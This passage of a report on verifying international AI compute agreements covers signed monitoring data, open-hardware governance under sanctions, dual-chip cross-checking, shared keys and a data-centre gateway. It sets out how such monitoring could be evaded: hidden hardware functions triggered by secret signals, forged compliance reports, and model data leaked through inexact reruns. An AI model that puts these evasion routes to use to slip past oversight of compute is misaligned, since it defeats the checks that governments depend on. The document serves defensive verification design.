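4. A secure network carries the signed data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where a computer checks the signature against the station's public key.
5. The centre makes the data, and its own analysis, available to the member states.

In simplified form, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{station key}}\big(\text{channel} \,\|\, \text{time} \,\|\, \text{measurements} \,\|\, \text{flags}\big)$$

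The timestamp stops anyone from passing off old data as new, as the inspector's random number does in an attestation. The flags can show that someone has opened the vault or the digitiser, moved the equipment or broken a seal. If someone without the key changes a measurement or removes a flag, the signature no longer matches.

According to CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, the programme of an April 2026 course, station operators learn to generate key pairs themselves, request certificates for the public keys and install those certificates. The private key stays at the station.

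This arrangement protects the data well from outsiders but less well from the host. Unless the equipment keeps the private key from its operators, they could copy it and sign invented measurements. They could also disturb the sensor, and the station would then validly sign misleading data.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories had considered a stricter design in the 1970s, for seismic stations that the United States and the Soviet Union might place on each other's territory. The monitoring state wanted to know that nobody had changed the data, while the host wanted to read everything the station sent, in case it included more than seismic data. Gustavus Simmons, who also discovered how to hide messages inside signatures, pointed out that public-key cryptography could satisfy both requirements. The station would send its data unencrypted with a signature, and keep the private key in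 a sealed package underground. The host could then read the data and check the signature but not forge one.

The Sandia design is a better model for a treaty module than the current CTBTO stations because the host never controls the key. Its weakness is the sealed package, which has to resist a host with plenty of time to open it. The CTBTO can tolerate a weaker seal because it does not depend on any one station.

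### How the stations check one another

An earthquake or explosion sends waves through the Earth, and seismologists know roughly how long these take to cover a given distance. They find the place and time that best fit all the stations' readings and then calculate how far each station is from this fit:

$$r_i = t_i - \big(t_0 + T_i\big)$$

Here *t<sub>i</sub>* is the arrival time at station *i*, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time of the event and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the expected travel time. The four unknowns are the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. If 20 stations record the event, 16 of the readings are surplus and can expose an error. A false arrival time that was off by ten seconds would usually stand out.

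Changes in signal strength are harder to spot. Seismologists measure magnitude on a logarithmic scale, so a host that halved the signal at its station would lower that station's estimate by log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 0.3. Estimates from stations that have not been tampered with can differ by that much for a single event. But thousands of earthquakes occur every year, and a station whose estimates were always too low would become obvious over many of them. These earthquakes serve as test signals that the host does not control and cannot stop from reaching other countries.

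Suppose A's station contains a hidden function that leaves earthquake signals unchanged and suppresses only the signal from A's own nuclear test. Earlier comparisons would not reveal it. However, stations outside A would still record the explosion, and the missing signal in A's data would be suspicious. When North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, tested its first nuclear device in 2006, more than 20 of the network's seismic stations detected it.

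All member states receive both the stations' data and the centre's products (CTBTO, 2025), which makes this check stronger. A government that doubts the centre can do the calculation itself and compare the result with readings from its own instruments, so it does not have to trust the multinational staff in Vienna.

### The Common Criteria arrangement

The equipment in both treaties is easier to judge than a chip. States have a very different arrangement for security products, the Common Criteria scheme, which defines seven levels of assurance, each with more demanding checks. In 1998 Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to accept certificates issued in one another's countries. About 30 countries now belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, though some accept certificates without issuing any.

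A manufacturer pays an approved laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national authority reviews the work and issues the certificate. Experts from other members periodically check that authority's methods. Unlike Open Skies members, who can send a team to examine each new type of aircraft, these members do not send a team to examine each product.

The United States belongs to the arrangement, but China and Russia do not. Both have national standards based on the same criteria and certify products themselves. Some other rivals are inside it, such as India and Pakistan. Their membership is weak evidence that a shared module would be acceptable, because recognition has narrow limits:

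- It generally stops at the second of the seven levels, or at requirements that members have written together for a type of product. At the second level, the developer does not have to show the laboratory its source code. The European Union has its own scheme for accepting higher levels among its members.
- The criteria do not cover the strength of the cryptographic algorithms themselves, which would be one of the main disputes in a joint US-Chinese design.
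- A government can refuse to recognise a certificate for reasons such as national security.

Even allies do not automatically accept one another's certificates for the most sensitive uses. Evaluations at the stricter levels can also miss flaws, as the weakness in Infineon's chips went undetected through about 80 of them. For rivals, the useful part of Common Criteria is its shared vocabulary. American and Chinese laboratories could describe a module's requirements and tests in the same terms, then evaluate it separately.

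| | Open Skies | Test-ban network | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing | The owner, with experts from any member that takes part | The CTBTO, with the station's operator | An approved laboratory in one country |
| What the result is compared with | Targets of known size | Technical specifications, then other stations' readings | Written security requirements |
| Checks after certification | An inspection before each flight | Continuous comparison, and a review after major changes | A review or new evaluation of a changed product |
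| What a doubtful state can do | Withhold its signature | Analyse the data itself | Refuse the certificate in certain cases |
| United States, Russia and China | The first two joined and left; China never joined | All three host certified stations | Only the United States belongs |

### What carries over to a security chip

Certifying the design once and then checking each copy more quickly would suit a treaty module well. The CTBTO has certified 293 stations over about 25 years, or roughly 12 a year, so nobody could give 100,000 modules the same individual attention. Experts from both states would be present at every certification test of the design.

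Checking the copies would be harder than it was for aircraft. An inspector with an X-ray machine can find an extra camera or radio receiver without damaging the aircraft. The equivalent search of a chip destroys it, so the two states would have to search a random sample of chips and rely on signatures that identify each module.

The two states could adopt some of the treaties' smaller rules almost unchanged. Inspectors should list their tools before and after a visit. Both states should receive identical copies of each report from a module, so that one state cannot give the other a different account from the one it gives a neutral body.

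The main difficulty is that a chip can pass every test and still contain a hidden function. A camera that shows 30-centimetre bars over the test target will normally show objects of the same size elsewhere, because its resolution depends on the lens and the height. But a module that has signed 1,000 reports correctly could still sign the next one incorrectly.

Digital cameras could in principle contain a similar trick, such as software that blurs the picture over one military base. But the observers know which base they are photographing and can compare the picture with satellite images or with what they see from the aircraft. A verifier who receives a signed total of an AI chip's operations usually has nothing so direct to compare it with.

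The nearest equivalent to flying over a target is to run a known calculation on A's chips. B's inspectors could choose the test's time and contents at random and make it resemble A's ordinary work, so that it is harder to recognise. The test would still miss a module that gives false reports only after receiving a secret signal from A, because A would not send the signal during a test.

A better defence against secret signals, used in the test-ban network, is to measure the same event with instruments that state A does not control. This works for explosions because they shake the ground in many countries, but a calculation inside an AI chip leaves few traces outside the building. The states would have to set up independent measurements themselves, for example with power meters, network monitors or a second module made by the other state.

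## Who controls an open hardware project when its members' governments are rivals

A module in service will eventually need corrections, so two states that adopt OpenTitan or Caliptra would depend on the organisation that maintains the design. A British company runs OpenTitan, and an American foundation hosts Caliptra. A rival government would want to know what these organisations could change or withhold, and what the British or American government could order them to do.

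### What an open licence does not give away

Both projects use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and manufacture the design for free. The contributor agreement in OpenTitan's *Technical Charter* makes these rights irrevocable, though a company that sues over patents in the code loses its own patent licence. If a Chinese laboratory downloaded OpenTitan today, lowRISC could not later withdraw permission to use that copy.

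The licence does not let anyone change the official copy, use the project's name, sign firmware or vote on decisions.

| What someone controls | OpenTitan | Caliptra | What a hostile controller could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official source code | lowRISC | The Linux Foundation's project company, with four founding companies approving changes | Reject repairs or accept a planted weakness |
| Name and compliance tests | lowRISC | Linux Foundation bodies own the name, and the four companies decide who may use it | Deny the label to a sound chip |
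| Keys that sign firmware | The chip's Silicon Creator and its owner | The chip maker and the owner | Install altered firmware or leave a flaw unrepaired |
| Membership and votes | lowRISC and the paying members | The four companies | Give one side influence and earlier warning of flaws |

Control over the project's name matters least. OpenTitan reserves its name for chips that meet a technical standard and that lowRISC's directors approve individually. Manufacturers must pass a trademark audit before they can claim to use Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. Two states could give their module another name and write their own tests.

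The signing keys matter most, because a published repair cannot be installed on any chip until the key holders sign it. A treaty would therefore have to specify who holds the keys, regardless of its terms on the source code.

Both projects keep their official code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions, though public code stayed readable. It restored full service in Iran in 2021 after obtaining a US licence. A government can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the code. Git, the program that tracks changes, includes the full history of the files in such a copy. GitHub stores the discussions about each change separately, and these are worth copying too because they often contain the developers' reasons.

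### Who votes on OpenTitan

lowRISC is a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that serve a stated public benefit. Its most committed partners, called gold members, pay fees, supply engineers and have one seat each on the governing board. OpenTitan lists board members from Google, Nuvoton, the German security company Giesecke & Devrient and lowRISC itself.

The final authority over the project is lowRISC, a British company. Under the charter, most board decisions need a unanimous vote, but no member's veto is final, because any member can refer a disagreement to lowRISC's directors. The directors also appoint a project director, who can accept or reject a design proposal alone, and they have to approve any change to the charter.

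OpenTitan's technical committee makes routine engineering decisions, and a proposal needs 75% of the votes cast to pass. The committee has five serving members, so a proposal needs four votes if all of them vote. lowRISC and Nuvoton have two members each, so either organisation could block a proposal alone.

This committee also appoints the committers, who can merge changes into the official code. Anyone can suggest a change, but lowRISC is wary of code that someone else might own, so most contributions come from members and universities, according to lowRISC's *Adopting best-in-class secure hardware becomes easier, faster and more affordable* (2026). The committee's minutes are confidential, so an outside government can see changes to the code but not all of the members' discussion about them.

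The charter's clauses conflict on what happens if the technical committee proposes a change to the certification standard and the board does not respond within a month. One clause treats the proposal as rejected, and another puts it into effect. The committee's current rules follow the second clause. Rivals would need one clear rule because they may lack the trust to settle the conflict informally.

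### Who votes on Caliptra

CHIPS Alliance is a fund within the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, and its technical work belongs to a Delaware company. *The CHIPS Alliance Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (Linux Foundation, 2022) prices a guaranteed board seat at $30,000 a year. Members must also join the Linux Foundation, which costs a company with 5,000 or more employees at least another $20,000. Members in cheaper classes elect shared representatives. The board usually decides by simple majority, but the foundation controls the money and must approve any change to the fund's charter.

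Chinese organisations have representatives on the board of CHIPS Alliance. The alliance's *Governance* lists nine board members, including one from ISCAS, the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one from VeriSilicon, a chip-design company based in Shanghai. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Qualcomm also have representatives on the board. ABI Research has also named Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, as a core member of the alliance.

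These seats carry no vote on Caliptra's design. Four American companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, founded the project and decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance. Any three can therefore approve a change, and any two can block one. The founders also decide the project's governance rules.

Chinese organisations can read and contribute to the Caliptra and OpenTitan designs, but they control neither. A Chinese engineer who signs Caliptra's contributor agreement can propose a change. Whitehead and Trippel's *Caliptra Contributing Process* requires a written proposal and the founders' approval for anything that affects the architecture, startup process or security. The founders' engineers then review the code, run the tests and sign off security-critical changes. OpenTitan has no member from mainland China on its board or technical committee.

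### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

Both designs contain processor cores that use the RISC-V instruction set, whose governing body has tried to protect itself from this rivalry. In November 2019 the RISC-V Foundation, an American non-profit, was preparing to leave the United States because foreign members feared US trade restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. Its successor, RISC-V International, incorporated in Switzerland in March 2020.

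RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V* says the move to Switzerland was meant to calm members' concerns, was not a response to any one country, and does not get around existing restrictions. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* instead attributes the move to a wish to avoid breaching US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. Membership grew from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, when 12 of the 24 top-tier members were Chinese and nine were American.

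Political pressure continued after the move. In October 2023 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, said Americans should need an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. On 2 November the committee announced a letter in which he and other lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to act (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). The department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the security implications. In 2025 CSIS still described limits on American companies as an option rather than a rule.

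According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the organisation's move to Switzerland means the US government can no longer stop it from publishing its standards or stop Chinese companies from helping to write them. The government can still restrict what Americans do in the organisation. Moving Caliptra to Switzerland would protect its files and meetings, but the US government could still stop its main engineers from working on it, because all four of its voting companies are American.

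The comparison is also imperfect because RISC-V International publishes only specifications. CSIS argues that the standard contains no sensitive technology, since companies compete on the processors they build with it. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish working circuit designs, so a government could more easily argue that helping a rival with them gives away something valuable.

### Huawei's reviewers and Russia's Linux maintainers

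In May 2019 the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, which meant exporters needed a licence to send the company anything that US export rules cover. The IEEE, an engineering society based in New York, responded by barring Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals. Chinese academics protested, and some resigned from the journals. On 2 June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules, the IEEE lifted the ban.

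The IEEE had excluded people because it was unsure what the law required, and the same uncertainty drove American companies out of some telecoms standards work. The Commerce Department issued an exemption for standards in 2020 and widened it in September 2022. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Impact on Technology and Innovation* says this resolved the matter. The IEEE got clarification within days, but the companies waited more than three years. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover a treaty module, which is a product design and not a standard.

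On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, removed about a dozen people from its list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". Most had Russian email addresses. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision. Another developer, James Bottomley, later explained that the rule applied to people working for companies under US sanctions, and that they could return if they documented that they no longer worked for such a company.

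The removed Russians lost their official role but kept their copies of the code. Russia's digital ministry responded by proposing a separate development community with other countries. A Chinese company could lose its role in Caliptra the same way, since the Linux Foundation supports both projects. The fund's charter forbids the board from excluding members on unreasonable or discriminatory grounds, but it cannot override American law. So far, the US government's main measure against Chinese technology companies has been the Entity List, which restricts exports. The sanctions in the Linux case go further and restrict almost any dealings with the target.

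### Which work counts as published

The US export exemption for published technology covers anything that its owner lets the public pass on freely, so Huawei can lawfully download OpenTitan despite being on the Entity List. Since 2021, publishers of encryption source code have had to notify the US government only if the cryptography is non-standard. China's SM2, SM3 and SM4 algorithms should count as standard because the International Organization for Standardization has adopted them. British and European rules similarly exempt technology in the public domain.

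China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption would cover OpenTitan, which is already public, but it is less clear whether it would cover new code. If officials decided that a circuit for counting an AI chip's operations was cluster technology, Chinese engineers might need a licence before they first published it.

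Much of the work around an open design is never published, and governments can restrict it.

| Activity | How exposed it is |
|---|---|
| Downloading, studying or changing the published files | Low, because the exemptions cover it |
| Publishing a correction | Low under US rules; the Chinese draft might require a simplified licence |
| Private support | High, because lowRISC gives members integration guides and certification documents that it does not publish |
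| Joint debugging | High, because engineers exchange unpublished code, test results and details of flaws |
| Fabrication | High, because masks, chips and factory equipment are goods and do not become exempt when the design is public |

Two states could reduce this exposure by publishing as much as possible. If engineers debug on a public mailing list, most of what they write is available to everyone. They could not discuss a newly discovered flaw there, because attackers would read it too.

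Advance warnings of security flaws would cause trouble even between willing partners. Gold members of OpenTitan learn about flaws before a fix exists. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them. If a Chinese company became a gold member and sold OpenTitan chips, its government might hear of a flaw while every module was still vulnerable. China would have the same worry about Google, because American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. A treaty project could at least remove either side's head start by telling both governments at the same time.

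### Four ways to share control

Suppose a researcher finds that an overlong message makes the module sign a report without checking it. State A, whose chips the module monitors, could use the flaw to forge reports. State B, the verifier, writes a short patch, but A rejects it because it suspects the new code will leak information. The table compares how four arrangements would handle this case.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main weakness | What happens to the disputed repair |
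|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral state hosts the project | Neither rival can give the organisation direct orders | Each rival still controls its own citizens and exports | The project can publish it, but cannot make A install it |
| Both states hold a frozen version | Nobody can slip in a later change | Old flaws stay | Nobody installs it, and the states have to work around the flaw |
| Each state maintains its own version | Neither depends on the other's engineers | The two versions drift apart | B adopts it and A does not, so their modules behave differently |
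| Both states approve every change | Neither can alter the modules alone | Either can block a good repair | A's veto keeps the flaw in service |

The organisation that owns the project's name and runs its meetings would benefit from being incorporated in a neutral country, but a neutral country can still impose sanctions. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, so a Swiss project might have had to exclude some of the same Linux maintainers.

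A frozen version suits the circuits and ROM code because nobody can change them in a finished chip. The two states would have to freeze a complete set of compatible parts, since Caliptra's developers release its RTL, ROM and firmware under separate version numbers. CHIPS Alliance warns, for example, that ROM version 2.0 needs RTL version 2.0.2 or later. Each state should keep copies of all ten code repositories and the design tools, and sign a hash of the whole collection. Git's own version labels are not enough because they usually rely on SHA-1, and researchers have been able to produce two files with the same SHA-1 hash since 2017.

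Freezing the firmware is riskier, because developers found many flaws in Caliptra's firmware within months of a release. In the example, A and B could put a filter in front of the module to block overlong messages. Some flaws would have no such workaround, and A and B would have to stop relying on the module or replace it.

If each state maintains its own version, or fork, an equivalence checker can show whether the two still behave alike. A repair makes them differ on purpose, so a plain comparison would fail. The engineers can instead define the set *V* of input sequences that trigger the flaw and ask the checker to prove that the old version *F*<sub>old</sub> and the repaired version *F*<sub>new</sub> agree everywhere else:

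$$F_{\text{new}}(x) = F_{\text{old}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \notin V$$

If *V* contains only sequences with an overlong message, A can confirm that the repair does not change any ordinary behaviour. Its experts then only need to examine how the new code handles overlong messages, and the simplest option is to reject them. This approach would settle many good-faith disputes, but it works less well for repairs that change timing or power use, because the checker does not compare those.

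Separate forks are less attractive as a permanent arrangement. Each version produces a different measurement when it starts, so the verifier would have to approve both and keep checking them against each other. The state with fewer engineers would also tend to copy the other's fixes, until it depended on its rival again. A fork is more useful as a threat, because each side has less to gain from obstructing the shared project if it knows the other could leave with a complete working copy.

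The best rule for firmware is that both states must approve it, and the chips can enforce this. Caliptra already supports separate signatures from the chip maker and the owner. Engineers could adapt this so that the module accepted new firmware only if both states had signed it. Neither state alone could then install a backdoor through an update, whichever organisation ran the repository.

### What to do when one side refuses a repair

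If two states must both sign a repair before it takes effect, either can benefit from delaying it. If a flaw lets state A forge reports, A may call the repair suspicious so that it can keep forging them. If the flaw instead lets outsiders read A's secrets, state B might stall. A time limit alone would not help, because if repairs took effect automatically after two weeks, B could force bad code into A's modules.

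The agreement could put the burden of a delayed repair on the state that refused it. Both states would always have to approve a change to a module's code, but either could stop relying on the module at once. If A rejected a repair to a flaw that allowed forgery, B would stop accepting reports from the affected modules, and A would have to admit more inspectors or suspend the work those modules covered. If B rejected a repair to a leak, A could disconnect the modules until the dispute ended without B treating this as a violation, although B could still send inspectors to watch the disconnected chips.

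The states should also require an objector to name the lines it distrusts and offer an alternative repair within a few days. In the example, A might accept a version that rejects any message over a fixed length. A's engineers could write it, and B could check it in an afternoon.

A firmware repair can be hard to reverse. Caliptra's changeable firmware has a security version number, which developers raise when they fix a critical flaw. A chip can record a minimum number in its fuses, after which it will never run firmware with a lower number. The two states should not raise the minimum until both have tested the repair. Until then, someone might reinstall the old firmware, but the module's reports would show which version was running, and the verifier could reject reports from the old one.

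## Doing without a chip that both sides trust

If two rival states each relied only on their own chips, they would not need to agree on a designer, a factory or a repair procedure. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommends this approach in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Cankaya wants researchers to strongly de-prioritise work on general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that both rivals could trust. Each state would instead install devices that only it trusts, and the devices would check one another's results.

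### Cankaya's case against shared chips

Cankaya argues that it is very hard to prove that a chip contains no hidden function. The better evidence for this comes from nuclear arms control. According to Cankaya's working paper, researchers in that field have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides trust, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. The paper quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. Cankaya also cites Trojans that change only the doping of the silicon, but these are weaker evidence because electron microscopes can reveal them in a small chip.

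A secure processor would also need secure parts around it. A device that reads an optical fibre, for example, needs a signal processor to turn light into bits. Cankaya says securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one government has to trust them. But Cankaya wants a system that states can add to existing AI chips within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%.

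The recommendation names general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, which are usually far larger than a root of trust. But the working paper also has a stricter rule that treats any information-processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state relying on it made and assembled it at home. Under that rule, neither the United States nor China could rely on an OpenTitan chip from a Taiwanese company.

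### The case for a shared module

Aarne and Petrie argued for a jointly trusted device in April 2025, before Cankaya's working paper. They expect that states could introduce a basic version relatively quickly and reach very high assurance given enough time. Their disagreement with Cankaya is therefore partly about how long states can wait.

A shared module could also do more than a device outside the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues note that its firmware could enforce rules as well as report on them. Baker and colleagues think security features inside AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, although untrusted suppliers are a severe problem for such features.

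Cankaya's own view of deterrence also supports the case for a shared module. Cankaya accepts that inspectors will check only a random sample of AI work, because a state that wants to stay undetected cannot risk being caught even once. Inspecting a random sample of modules deters sabotage in the same way, unless a saboteur finds a change that no laboratory can detect.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a shared data centre where inspectors could rerun a rival's AI work. It suggests that mutual confidence in the hardware might take years of collaboration, and notes that open-source processors are far slower than AI chips. This supports Cankaya's view of AI accelerators, but is weaker evidence against a shared root of trust, which does not need to be fast.

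### How two processors check each other

The simplest way to avoid relying on one shared processor is to use two. In Aarne and Petrie's version, each bloc designs and makes a chip to the same specification. A compliance report could then pass through these steps:

1. *Shared input.* Both chips receive the inspector's random number, the startup measurements and the AI chip's operation count.
2. *Separate calculation.* Each chip prepares the report without seeing the other's result.
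3. *Comparison.* A buffer holds both results while a small circuit, the comparator, checks them bit by bit.
4. *Release.* If every bit matches, both chips sign the report and it leaves the device. If any bit differs, nothing leaves.

The comparison has to come before the signatures, because the random numbers in ECDSA would make two honest chips' signatures differ.

The comparator can be very simple. If *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the next bits of the two results, it only has to update a single stored bit *d*:

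$$d \leftarrow d \lor (a_i \oplus b_i)$$

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 when the two bits differ, and ∨ means "or". The bit *d* starts at 0, changes to 1 at the first difference and stays at 1. Apart from the buffer, this takes a few logic gates and one memory cell.

A false report can leave the device only if both chips produce the same false result. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) warn in *Verifiable ASICs* that using two foundries gives no assurance if the foundries collude. Rival governments have little reason to collude, so a flaw that both chips share is a more realistic danger.

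Aarne and Petrie think states could accept a rise in overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. Countries outside the two blocs could rely on the device too, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. The method works best with only two blocs, because each further bloc would need a chip of its own.

### What happens when the results differ

A mismatch does not show which chip is wrong, or why. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, one team may have misread the specification, or one chip may have been rigged to give false results. Cankaya warns in a working paper that deterrence weakens if a cheater can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. The states would therefore have to learn during testing which false alarms are typical, and agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

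Either state could also cause a mismatch on purpose. If A, the prover, had exceeded the computing limit, it could make its own chip give a wrong result so that no report left the device. B could do the same to stop A's work if a mismatch locked the whole device, as Aarne and Petrie suggest it might. For a treaty that only verifies compliance, withholding the report and leaving the AI chip running would be safer. Inspectors from both states could then feed the recorded input to fresh copies of both chips. Frequent faults in one state's chips would be suspicious even if each looked like an accident.

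Duplication makes false reports less likely but interruptions more likely. If each chip independently had a 10% chance of being sabotaged, there would be a 1% chance that both were and a 19% chance that at least one was. A third chip with majority voting would stop a single state from halting the system. But A could then be outvoted about what leaves its building, so a state worried about its secrets would probably insist on unanimity.

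Both states still have to trust the comparator, because a corrupted one could release B's result unchecked or invent mismatches for A. They also have to trust the enclosure, since anyone who reached the wires inside could bypass the comparison. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. Engineers could build the comparator from parts large enough to inspect under an ordinary microscope, but the enclosure would be as hard to make as one for a single shared module.

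### A key divided among chips from different makers

Mavroudis and colleagues built and tested a related device, Myst, in which several chips hold shares of one key and together produce a single signature. Its circuit board carries 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, with each chip in a group from a different manufacturer. No one has to trust the programmable chip that carries messages between the smart-card chips.

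To create a key, each chip *i* chooses a secret *x<sub>i</sub>* and multiplies a public point *G* on an elliptic curve by it, which gives *Y<sub>i</sub>*. The chips exchange these points by the same hash-and-reveal method that two states could use to pick a design's constants. The group's private key *x* and public key *Y* are

$$x = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad Y = Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3 = xG$$

No chip ever calculates *x*. For a signature, each chip combines its share with a one-time secret *r<sub>i</sub>* and a number *e* that depends on the message. The computer that requested the signature then adds the three results:

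$$\sigma = \sum_{i=1}^{3} (r_i - x_i e) \pmod n$$

As before, *n* is a constant of the curve. Anyone can check the result against *Y*.

All 40 groups together produced 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second. One group needed about half a second per signature, and groups of up to ten chips were no slower than a single chip. This is easily fast enough for a module that signs one report a minute.

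The key stays secret as long as at least one chip in the group is honest. If each of *k* chips is independently dishonest with probability *q*, then

$$P(\text{secure}) = 1 - q^k$$

With three chips and a 10% chance for each, this gives 99.9%. A government that made one of the chips itself would not need the estimate, because it would already have a chip it trusted.

One dishonest chip can still halt its group, and a manufacturer with a chip in every group could halt all 40. Requiring only two of three chips would prevent this, but two colluding chips could then recover the key.

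Myst protects the key but does not check whether a message is true, so a compromised computer with permission to use the device could have it sign a false report. In a treaty module, each chip would have to check the measurements itself before contributing to the signature. The states would also need a newer signature scheme, because a quantum computer could forge Myst's signatures. In 2021 Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues published a fast attack on several shared signature schemes with a similar structure.

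### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

A state may trust its own foundry, but the chips made there may be too slow for some tasks. Wahby and colleagues designed Zebra, a system in which a fast, untrusted chip does the work and proves to a slower, trusted chip that the answer is correct.

The two chips treat the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip asks unpredictable questions about each layer, and the answers have to agree with one another, the input and the output. For *d* layers of *G* operations, with input *x* and output *y*, the work grows roughly as

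$$\text{direct calculation} \sim dG, \qquad \text{checking} \sim d\log_2 G + |x| + |y|$$

For a calculation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, and an input and output of the same width, the direct calculation takes about 328,000 steps. The check takes about 33,000, not counting the extra work in each checking step. If the chips work with numbers modulo 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, the chance that a wrong answer passes is below one in 10<sup>15</sup>.

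This arrangement outperforms the trusted chip alone only under narrow conditions. The fast chip's manufacturing process has to be more than a decade ahead of the trusted one, and the task needs tens of thousands of operations that are mostly additions and multiplications. Wahby and colleagues compared a trusted 350-nanometre process with an untrusted 7-nanometre one. Zebra performed two to three times better than the trusted process alone on large inputs to a mathematical transform used in signal processing and cryptography, and about twice as well on several hundred parallel elliptic-curve calculations. These figures come from design software and simulations, not a finished chip. Even under favourable conditions, Zebra requires orders of magnitude more resources than running the fast chip unchecked.

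The trusted chip also needs a supply of questions that someone else has prepared. At 10,000 calculations a second, a ten-terabyte drive full of questions would run out in about a day. Wahby and several co-authors acknowledged in a 2017 follow-up (abstract in the CPS-VO research library) that such cost comparisons ignore this preparation. The real advantage may therefore be smaller.

Zebra is a poor fit for a treaty module. A root of trust does too little calculation to benefit, and AI chips use rounded decimal arithmetic and comparisons that are hard to express efficiently in Zebra's form. Cankaya's working paper describes a simpler way to use an untrusted fast chip. A small trusted device sends the chip the inputs of a calculation but withholds the result that the prover claimed. The chip cannot copy the claimed result, so it has to do the calculation to produce a matching one.

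Cankaya would prefer mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the data if they required little enough computation. One system needs 803 seconds on a 2020 Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model. At that rate, one A100 could check about 108 randomly chosen passes a day. If all of them were correct, the verifier could be 95% confident that at most about 2.7% of that day's passes were incorrect.

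### The secure gateway

Cankaya and colleagues apply cross-checking to a complete device, a gateway on every data link between an AI data centre and the outside world. Suppose that A owns the data centre and B is the verifier. The gateway works as follows:

1. *Joint random numbers.* A's and B's devices generate random numbers together, again by the hash-and-reveal method.
2. *Cleaning.* A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender could otherwise choose freely, and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Both states watch its output and confirm that it used the agreed values.
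3. *Hashing.* A processor that B trusts hashes the contents of the packets in groups.
4. *Delivery.* A receives a copy of the hashes and recalculates them from its own record of the traffic. A's equipment then re-times the hashes, and B's processor checks that A has not changed them.
5. *Storage.* B receives only the hashes, while A keeps the data behind them.

The copies come from passive optical splitters. In the simplest kind, a manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that the light divides between them. A splitter contains no programmable logic, and inspectors can examine it with a microscope. They can also take one apart in a laboratory and swap in another without redesigning the system.

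B can later pick hashes at random and require A to produce the matching data. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya's reference architecture adds a place inside A's facility to examine the data. It has at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, with no outside connection except the monitored links. Each cluster reassembles the data, reruns the AI calculation and checks it against the agreed rules. A result goes to both states only if all the clusters agree. The environment might fit in three server racks. It would need stricter protection than the gateway, because B's machines would handle A's models and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

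### The gateway's cost and limits

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a much smaller amount for parts. For a full data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, they estimate outgoing traffic of up to 40 gigabytes a second, which a single programmable chip costing $4,000 or less could hash. Hard drives to store a year of that traffic would cost up to €22.5 million, under 1% of the data centre's cost. These estimates are deliberately high, but they leave out the guards and the secure evaluation environment.

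As of June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had not tested the gateway in hardware. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link. Engineers have built the main components separately, but nobody has shown that they work together against a hostile government. One team turned a programmable network switch into an active warden for 100-gigabit links, and Germany's stock exchange has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

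Cankaya and colleagues state several other limits:

- The gateway has to be the only way for data to leave the building. Guards and sensors have to ensure this, and the design does not specify how.
- It records traffic at the boundary and does not directly observe the calculations inside. A hidden job could still run if its results stayed in the building.
- Reruns do not always reproduce an AI model's answers exactly, so some hidden information could pass in them. The worst-case estimate for 200,000 AI chips is about 40 megabits a second, enough to carry out a large model within days. Exact reruns would close most of this gap, and recent work suggests that they are feasible if A records the settings of each calculation.
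- The gateway does not limit hidden messages coming into the data centre.

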